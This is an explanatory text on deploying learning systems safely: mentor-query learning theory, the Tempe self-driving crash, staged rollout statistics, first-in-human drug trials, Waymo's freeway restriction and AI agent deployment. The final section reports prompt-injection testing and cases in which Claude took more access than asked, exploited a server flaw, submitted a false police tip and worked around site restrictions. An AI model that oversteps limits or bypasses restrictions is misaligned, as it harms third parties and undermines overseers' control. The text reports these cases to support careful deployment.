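Even this assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner's questions become rare, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so in some worlds the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the learner knows $L$ and every future input.

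The proof uses an example with many small risks. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next. With $L=1$, the risk added by the wrong action rises from zero at a section's edges to 0.00005 in the middle, and averages 0.000025.

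Suppose the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries a tiny risk, but the risks add up to about 11. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then around $e^{-11}$, or less than one in 50,000.

This world is hard because the mentor's policy can switch thousands of times, and in the proof the number of switches can grow without limit as the run gets longer. A nurse who stops the insulin below some fixed reading is much easier to learn from, because a few answers show roughly where the cut-off is.

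### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for rules with a single cut-off. If it is finite, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any one region, the learner can achieve both aims. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, covers inputs that an adversary picks. The method works like this:

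1. Give every candidate policy in the family a weight.
2. For each new input, draw a policy at random according to the weights and note the action it proposes.
3. Look for the nearest earlier question that the mentor answered with that same action. If it is further away than a set distance, ask the mentor and do what the mentor does.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. In some randomly chosen rounds, ask anyway, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

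The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do. An earlier answer supports a proposed action only if both the situation and the action are similar. If the nurse gave 1 unit at a glucose of 140, the pump may give 1 unit at 141, but that answer doesn't support giving 3 units.

This learner's behaviour depends only on the inputs and the mentor's answers, so it works without a definition of catastrophe, and the guarantee covers every kind of harm that satisfies the similarity assumption. The designer uses knowledge of the danger to choose the measure of similarity.

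### The price of a question

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner asks the mentor whenever an input is more than 0.05 from every input it has already asked about. The inputs it asks about are then all more than 0.05 apart, so it asks at most about 20 questions. If three numbers describe each input, the limit is on the order of $20^3$, or 8,000 questions, which would take the mentor 133 hours at a minute per answer. With ten numbers, the limit is about 10 trillion questions.

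These counts don't account for the rule that an earlier answer must match the proposed action. The bound Plaut and colleagues prove is proportional to the number of actions, so a pump with five infusion rates might require up to 100 questions in one dimension and 40,000 in three.

A distance of 0.05 is also a loose threshold. With $L=1$, reusing an answer from that far away could add five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. To keep the added risk of each reused answer below one in a thousand, the learner would have to ask whenever it was more than 0.001 away, which would take about 1,000 questions on the interval and a billion in the cube.

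The system asks most of its questions early, when nearly everything is unfamiliar, so a team would need the most mentors in the first weeks. Records of past cases could reduce the mentors' work. Plaut and colleagues expect that, with such records, a mentor would not have to cover the whole range of inputs by answering questions.

Measuring similarity is harder than getting answers from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres should usually mean much the same, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, two very different cases would count as similar under a measure based only on size. Their method needs exact distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one. When the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the learner doesn't ask for help, and the mentor can't tell that help was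 needed.

### When an action changes everything after it

In the 2024 model, the learner and mentor are judged on the same sequence of inputs, and the learner's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues drop both limits in the later paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Actions now determine which states come next, some changes are irreversible, nobody resets the system, and the learner has to earn reward. The learner and mentor start in the same state, but each then follows its own sequence of states. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that picks Hell while its mentor picks Heaven earns less reward than the mentor on every later step.

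The algorithm stays the same. If its total excess risk in the catastrophe problem is at most $\delta$, its expected loss of reward over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$ and 10,000 steps, this bound is about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000.

The learner can earn less reward than the mentor by being in worse states or by acting worse in the states it is in. The distance check directly limits the loss from worse actions. To limit the loss from worse states, the proof roughly counts a step as a catastrophe if it takes the learner somewhere the mentor's action would not have led. If such steps are unlikely over the whole run, the learner's run and the mentor's run look alike almost all the time.

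Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions and the lost reward both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is how many numbers describe a state. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions for $n=1$ and 534,000 for $n=10$, so in the second case the learner asks on more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues say plainly that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. What they have proved is that learning with irreversible errors is possible at all when there is a mentor, even with infinitely many states.

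### An advisor who only has to be safe

A learner that only matches a mediocre mentor will be mediocre too. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a stronger guarantee and requires less of the person, here called an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers what the learner can achieve, and in every state must have more than some small probability, say 5%, of taking the best long-term action. A nurse who chose among safe doses almost at random would qualify, and the learner would still approach the best possible policy over a long enough run.

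The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The procedure is:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follow the policy that would be best if it were true.
2. Before each action, check whether every hypothesis still on the list says that the advisor might take it here. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the learner takes it.
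3. Otherwise, delegate. The advisor acts, and the learner observes the action and its result.
4. Update the probabilities, drop any hypothesis that has become too unlikely, and draw a new one after a fixed number of steps.

Each delegation can teach the learner both how the world works and which actions are safe. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the effective length of the run, and the lost reward grows as the three-quarter power of that length. Ignoring constant factors, a run of a million steps would need about 32 delegations and lose about 32,000 units of reward.

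The constants in the bound on lost reward are large. With ten hypotheses, five actions, the 5% advisor and a world where an ordinary mistake loses about one step's reward, the bound is uninformative until the run is longer than about 115 million steps, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1. The method also requires a true hypothesis on its list, and it works only with finitely many states.

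The requirement that the advisor never enter a trap is so strict that a doctor who makes one fatal mistake in a career fails it. The learner also takes whatever the advisor does as proof of safety, so after one such mistake it would class the fatal action as safe in that state. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the research institute Kosoy was then associated with, acknowledges that the models make many unrealistic assumptions. It also describes a variant in which the learner can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone.

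### The test-car crash in Tempe

None of these proofs covers a supervisor who looks away. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

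| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead |
| 1.2 seconds | The software concludes that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. In a later test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in almost ten seconds at 45 miles an hour.

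The operator had completed a three-week training course and had recently received a performance award. She had driven this route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that nearly always works.

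If a danger arises at a random moment, there is about a one-in-three chance that such an operator is looking down. Better driving skills would not help her stop the hazards she doesn't see. The robot operator who steers for 24 seconds in 131 minutes has a similar job, though the stakes are lower.

The company's design made things worse by using the operator as a substitute for other protection. The software held back braking for a second, partly to give her time to act. After that second, it was designed to brake hard only if braking could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. A camera filmed the operator throughout the trip. The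 NTSB blamed her inattention first, but it listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes.

An earlier moment in the trip suggests that asking the operator for help might have prevented the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had warned her when it first detected the pedestrian, and she had reacted as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds, or about 52 metres, left before reaching the pedestrian. Braking at the software's own limit would have stopped the car in about 29 metres. The software could have based a warning on its own repeated switching between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. But one quick response is weak evidence, and operators might have learned to ignore the warnings if the car had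 given one for every object it had trouble classifying.

### Testing the supervisor

A team that relies on a human supervisor should test that person as part of the system. It can plant harmless imitations of hazards at unpredictable times and count how many the supervisor catches. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the supervisor has to catch 29 in a row, and to show that it is below 1%, 299 in a row. The tests have to continue throughout the deployment, because how well a supervisor does in the first week, while still alert, does little to predict how well they will do after dozens of uneventful trips.

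The team should time the whole response, from when the hazard appears until the safe action takes effect. A car going 45 miles an hour travels 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds that a person needed per frame of Pong.

An alert mentor can still be wrong, so the team also needs to check competence. It can mix old cases with known outcomes into the mentor's questions, or put the same question to two mentors who cannot see each other's answers. Answering faster than anyone could read the question suggests that a mentor is approving by habit. Users may do the same with the permission prompts that AI agents show them.

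The most worrying sign in a learner that asks questions is that it asks too few. If the pump moves to a ward with different patients and the learner does not ask more often, its detector of unfamiliar cases has probably failed. Reviewing only the questions would not reveal this, so someone also has to review a random sample of the actions the learner took without asking. Someone has to do the same for the actions a Blocker let through, especially after a sudden rise in reward. In Road Runner, for example, the learner kept returning to the corner of the screen because dying there earned points.

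## Widening deployment in stages

A team can miss a danger even with an alert supervisor and a good fallback. Deploying the system in stages limits the damage when that happens. A *stage* is a period of deployment with fixed limits on users, actions and possible damage. The team loosens these limits only after seeing how the system behaves within them. In the first stage, the team still has to assume that it can repair the worst harm possible within the limits.

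### Limits, gates and retreats

Before a stage begins, the team should write down what it will limit, what it will measure, which result opens the next stage and which result forces a retreat. For the insulin pump, the plan might look like this (the numbers are invented, and an "emergency" is a glucose low that the patient cannot treat alone):

| Stage | Limits for 30 days | Measurements | Gate to the next stage | Retreat |
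|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hospital patients, doses within 10% of the old program's | Glucose, symptoms, interventions by nurses | No emergency in 300 patient-days | The first emergency |
| 2 | 100 hospital patients, doses within 30% | The same | At most 3 emergencies in 3,000 patient-days | The fourth emergency |
| 3 | 20 patients at home, doses within 30% | The same, plus calls to the clinic | At most 1 emergency in 600 patient-days | The second emergency |

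The number of patients falls in stage 3 because home is a new setting. The dose limits stay the same, so if emergencies become more common, the change of setting is the likely cause. The pump should enforce these limits with separate, simple software that the learning program cannot alter.

A gate can reject a new program that is as safe as the old one, or pass one that is more dangerous. Suppose patients on the old program have one emergency per 1,000 patient-days. An equally safe new program still has a 26% chance of an emergency during stage 1, so a gate that allows no emergencies rejects it about one time in four. At stage 2, the same rule would reject it 95% of the time. The stage 2 gate in the table rejects it about 35% of the time, and passes a program with three times the old emergency rate about 2% of the time.

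The team should set these numbers before the data arrive, because people who want to expand can usually find a reason to excuse one bad result. It should also keep the old program installed and practise switching back to it.

California applies this pattern to driverless cars. Rules approved in April 2026 require manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also approves the operating area and the vehicle model, as a regulatory filing by the driverless-taxi company Waymo shows.

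According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test self-driving cars with a driver, and six have received one to test without a driver. Companies can also lose permits, as Cruise did with both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each trial has the same independent chance $p$ of harm. The chance of $n$ trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

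$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

The 300 patient-days without an emergency in stage 1 therefore put the upper limit on the rate at one emergency per 100 patient-days, ten times the old program's rate. California's 50,000 miles, if driven without an injury, would put the limit at 60 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 per million on comparable city streets, so the mileage alone could not show that a car is even a tenth as safe as a human driver.

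In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Reported injuries are far more common, so the same fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

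These figures assume no deaths. One death would raise the limit from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety through test-driving alone before they sell the cars.

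If the harm rate is at the limit of $3/n$, a second stage of the same size will cause three harms on average, and one ten times larger will cause 30. The pump's move from 300 to 3,000 patient-days could therefore lead to about 30 emergencies, even after a first stage with none. The rule that ends stage 2 at the fourth emergency would prevent most of them.

As with the nurses' records, the count should include only independent trials, so thirty days with one patient are worth less than one day with each of thirty. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if assessors doubt that tests are independent, their confidence in a low failure rate can eventually fall as tests without failures accumulate. A very long run without failures would also occur if each test nearly repeated the last. A few failures can help, because their pattern gives evidence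 of how closely the tests are linked.

### Bootstrapping confidence

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how likely a system is to cause any harm during the next stage, which is an easier question than whether it meets a very low failure rate. They answer it by combining the system's harm-free record so far with a prior belief.

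Suppose the team is 90% sure that the system has no dangerous fault and will never fail. The team assumes nothing about how often a faulty system would fail, so it always uses the worst case. In the first period, the worst case is that a faulty system is certain to fail, so the chance of failure could be as high as 10%.

If the first period is clean, that worst case is no longer possible, because such a system would already have failed. A faulty system that hardly ever fails could easily have got through, but it is unlikely to fail in the second period either. The worst case now lies in between. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system gets through one period. The chance of failure in a second, equal period is then

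$$\frac{0.1\,x(1-x)}{0.9+0.1\,x}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the system is faulty, survives the first period and fails in the second. The denominator is the chance that the first period is clean. The fraction is largest, at 0.026, when $x$ is about 0.49. One clean period therefore cuts the worst-case chance of failure from 10% to about 2.6%.

The same calculation for other prior beliefs gives these upper limits on the chance of failure:

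| Prior belief that the system never fails | First period | Second period, after one clean | Eleventh period, after ten clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% | 0.37% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.035% |

With no prior belief, clean periods don't lower the limit, because a system that was almost certain to fail might have been lucky. A team with a 50% belief needs ten clean periods to reach the limit that a team with a 90% belief reaches after one. The prior also caps the risk over the system's whole life, so if the team's 90% belief is justified, the chance that the system ever fails is at most 10%.

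A team can also use the method to choose the size of the next stage. With a prior belief of 92%, it can be 95% confident of no failure over five times as much operation as it has already observed. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles built for a controlled site run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the period covered above 15 months, which gives the operator more time to notice a problem before that period ends.

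Under this method, a single failure removes all confidence in the system, because it shows that the system is not fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when even one accident would be alarming. The method stops being useful once a fleet is so large that even an acceptably safe system would have occasional accidents.

### Where the prior belief comes from

For the first stage, the prior belief has to come from evidence such as design inspections, proofs about parts of the software, simulation, closed-track tests and the record of similar systems.

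Bishop and colleagues consider a belief in zero failures plausible only for very simple functions, such as a monitor that brakes for fixed obstacles in a factory or mine. For a car on public roads, they suggest believing only that the failure rate is below a small bound. In their example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that the car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres.

This weaker belief limits what the team can learn. If the bound is one failure per 1,000 trials, the method still predicts that rate after a billion clean trials. To tighten the bound, the team has to keep testing and verifying the system in other ways.

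Experts can also be badly wrong about systems they have checked at great expense. According to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further examples.

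In a set of slides, Strigini (2025) shows that a small doubt about a safety analysis can account for most of the overall risk. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the real figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, 10,000 times the analysis's estimate.

A strong prior would greatly reduce the test-driving needed. If assessors were already 90% sure that a driverless car was a hundred times safer than the target, about 69 million miles without a death would be enough, instead of 275 million. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) says that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the level of safety now expected of such cars.

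### The first dose in people

Medicine has the most developed practice of starting small, partly because of a trial that went wrong. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Their dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated for four weeks.

*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the men began to suffer a violent immune reaction within minutes of the infusion, and that all six went into intensive care with multiple organ failure. The staff had left no proper interval between volunteers, and the first was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug. Some of the men suffered permanent injury, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design. If the staff had waited a few hours after the first infusion, the drug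 would probably have harmed only one man.

The trial set its human dose by dividing the monkeys' dose by 500. This safety margin depended on a prior belief that monkeys would respond much as people do. The monkeys never had the reaction that people had, so the division did not correct for it. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of how researchers choose human doses, attributes the failure to differences between monkeys and people in which immune cells carry the drug's target.

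The disaster changed how researchers choose the first dose and how staff give it. For high-risk biological drugs, researchers now start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in people. Previously, they could start from a fraction of the highest dose that had not harmed animals. Trials also use *sentinel dosing*, in which one volunteer receives the drug first and staff wait before treating the others.

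The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes the design of early trials as an attempt to reduce uncertainty step by step. Before each study, the sponsor has to identify the possible risks and plan how to handle them. The agency's announcement *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) also lists stopping criteria, continuous review of new safety data and rules for moving to the next dose. The agency first issued the guideline in 2007. It revised the guideline after a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016 left one volunteer dead and put five in hospital, as The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials* (2017).

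Cancer trials often use a very simple gate called the 3+3 rule. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* sets it out as follows:

1. Give the same dose to three patients.
2. If none has a severe side effect, move to the next higher dose with three new patients.
3. If one does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Raise the dose only if none of these three has a severe side effect.
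4. If two or more of the three or six patients have one, stop. The maximum tolerated dose is then the one below.

If a dose causes severe side effects in a share $p$ of patients, the chance of moving on to a higher one is

$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2\,(1-p)^3.$$

The probability that the rule raises the dose is about 0.91 when $p$ is 10%, 0.49 when it is 30% and 0.17 when it is 50%, so the rule raises the dose about one time in six even when the current dose severely harms half the patients.

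The earlier gates give some protection. If successive doses harm 10%, 30% and 50% of patients, only about 8% of trials go beyond the third dose. If the designers leave out the middle dose, the share doubles to 16%. Small steps are useful because each one adds another chance to stop the trial.

Such small groups still leave great uncertainty about the true rate of severe side effects. *AplusB*, which presents a program for comparing trial designs, gives a 95% interval for that rate of 0 to 71% when none of three patients has a severe side effect, and 0.4% to 64% when one of six does. Even so, *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found that about 74% of early cancer trials from 2020 to 2022 used the rule, down from 88% in an earlier review.

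The rule is designed to find a dose that causes severe side effects in roughly a fifth of patients, a rate that people with advanced cancer may accept. It would be useless for the pump because it would approve the new dosing program more than 99.8% of the time, whether the program caused an emergency in one patient in 100 or one in 1,000.

### Waymo's move to the freeway

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars.

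These are Waymo's own comparisons, but its crash data come from reports required by a federal order, and other researchers can download the list of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently examined about 50 million driverless miles and concluded, in the title of its article, that *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't answer their question. Their calculation requires a record with no deaths, from a system that doesn't change and drives on the same mix of roads as the human drivers it is compared with.

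The $3/n$ rule also shows that equally clean records can differ in strength. Waymo's data include no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta:

| City | Driverless miles | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

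The Los Angeles record is good evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, but the Atlanta record alone does not rule out a higher rate.

All the human benchmarks exclude freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

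Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV imposed the restriction because three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and because of a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The DMV noted that cars kept driving into construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May. It will lift the new restriction once Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

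*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both deployment and driverless testing. Waymo also paused freeway rides outside California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained specialists continued, as EconoTimes reported in *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo thus went back a stage on freeways but not on city streets.

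The freeway was a new setting, and the record from city streets was weak evidence about how the cars would handle a closure there. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that a record from summer driving does not show that a car is safe in winter. A fleet-wide average can also hide a high crash rate in one setting. If 2% of a fleet's miles were on freeways and its crash rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate would be only 18% higher than the rate elsewhere. A team therefore needs separate limits, measurements and gates for each setting.

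For this hazard, it also needs to count each encounter with a construction closure as one trial, however many miles the car drives in between. If Waymo's cars handled 300 closures correctly after a fix, the 95% upper limit on the chance of entering the next one would be 1%. Freeway tests with specialists can supply these encounters while someone is ready to take over.

The DMV issued its order because cars had entered construction zones, without waiting for a worker to be hurt. Near misses like these are good triggers for scaling back deployment because they are usually more common than injuries. The team has to record them and decide in advance how many are too many.

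### When stages mislead

A stage can end before the harm appears. In the 1990s, researchers tested fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Attarwala reports that a pilot study of 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, showed no sign of liver damage at first. In the 13th week of the next study, one patient suddenly developed liver damage. The researchers took all the patients off the drug, but seven others still became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

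Retreating quickly did not save these patients because the drug had already done the damage. Rapid expansion makes delayed harms more dangerous. If the number of users doubles every month and a harm takes three months to appear, eight times as many people will be using the system when the first case appears. A team can slow the expansion and keep following its earliest users, but it has to guess how long to wait.

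Other harms affect every copy of a system at once. Suppose 10,000 pumps run the same software for 30 days without trouble. For faults that affect pumps independently, that is 300,000 trials, and the limit is one failure per 100,000 pump-days. But for a fault in a server that all the pumps use, it is only 30 trials, one per day, so the chance of a failure tomorrow could still be 10%. That failure would affect all 10,000 patients before anyone could retreat. Releasing an update to a few pumps first helps against faults in the update but not against a server failure, so each pump has to be able to dose safely without the server. Staged releases of AI models have the same weakness when every user depends on the same model.

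Rare harms can go undetected at every stage. A fault that causes one death per 10,000 patient-days has a 74% chance of causing none in a stage of 3,000 patient-days. With a million patients on the pump, the same fault would kill about 100 people a day. If a harm is too rare to appear in any stage of practical size, the team has to look for it by other means, such as analysing the design or creating the dangerous conditions in a simulator.

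Finally, the system may change between stages. The calculation by Bishop and colleagues assumes a constant failure rate, which is certain only if neither the system nor its use changes. A pump that updates its policy every night does not meet this condition. The team can freeze the policy during each stage and treat every update as a new system, but then each update resets the clean record to zero.

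For the old record to still count as some evidence of safety after an update, there must be an argument that the update made the system no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing evidence after a change, based on assumptions about improvement or prior confidence that the software has no faults. Bishop and colleagues caution that with machine learning, an attempted repair may not lower the failure rate, and Waymo's corrective steps in May did not end the construction-zone incidents.

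Even a frozen system can violate the assumption if it behaves differently when the stakes are higher, because the early stages are deliberately low-stakes.

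## Giving a new AI agent its first real work

An AI agent starts with far more knowledge than a robot that learns from nothing and has to find out that walls are hard. The agent's developer has already trained it on human text and tested it, often with simulated tools. The model usually doesn't change while it works, so the people who deploy it do most of the learning. They don't yet know how it will behave with their tools, permissions and users.

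Suppose an online shop that gets 500 customer requests a day wants an agent to answer them and issue refunds (all figures in this example are invented). For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply and, if the shop's rules allow it, issues a refund. The developer may have tested the agent on thousands of imaginary refunds, but never with this shop's rules, its payment software or the customers who try to cheat it.

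The shop can learn a little about the agent before it does anything. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, which avoids the cost and risk of observing it at work. Inspecting the code might show that the payment tool accepts any amount, but it can't show how often the agent will misread a refund rule.

### Which actions the shop can reverse

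Most of what agents did in early 2026 was easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool), and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude judged each call in isolation, and some calls may have come from simulations. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files.

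The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the refund agent does that for every request. The shop therefore has to go through the agent's actions one by one. For the first weeks in which the agent acts alone, it might choose these limits:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing changes, but the shop can't take back details that reach the wrong person | Only orders of the customer who has logged in |
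| Reply to a customer | No | Fixed wording for anything about money |
| Issue a refund | Only until the payment leaves | $20 per order and $1,000 a day in total, with a 24-hour wait before payment |
| Change a delivery address | Only until the parcel leaves | A clerk approves each change |
| Delete an account | Not reliably | The agent has no tool for it |

The $20 cap applies to the whole order because an agent that could pay $20 at a time might pay a $60 refund in three parts. Like the pump's dose limits, all these limits belong in software that the agent cannot alter, which here is the shop's payment and order software.

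An agent may also choose more access than its task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, caught the mismatch. In this mode, a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

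What the agent reads can be dangerous too. A customer could write that the manager has already approved a full refund, or hide instructions to the agent in an attached document. This is called *prompt injection*. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, tested 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

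The classifier probably contributed little to this result, since attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts without it. If repeats of the same attack tend to turn out the same way, the 720 attempts amount to only 72 independent trials, and by the $3/n$ rule new attacks could still succeed about 4% of the time. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, whereas a persistent cheat could adapt to the shop's own agent.

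### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
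- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

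The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (date from CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. The delay covers both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it.

The initial safe set was wrongly assumed to be safe. The task let the agent practice with anything a random web page offers. This is safe on a page that only displays text, but some pages have a form that sends a message to real people, and nothing blocked the agent from submitting it.

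The cases where Claude got around limits contradict a different assumption, that an agent will stop when it meets a restriction. Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

In the earlier, more severe incidents, Claude was also mistaken about where it was. Anthropic found that it tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. A model that mistakes the real world for a test can do damage directly, whereas recognizing a test only distorts the results. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks.

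Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This moves the evaluations back one stage and makes them more dependent on imitation websites.

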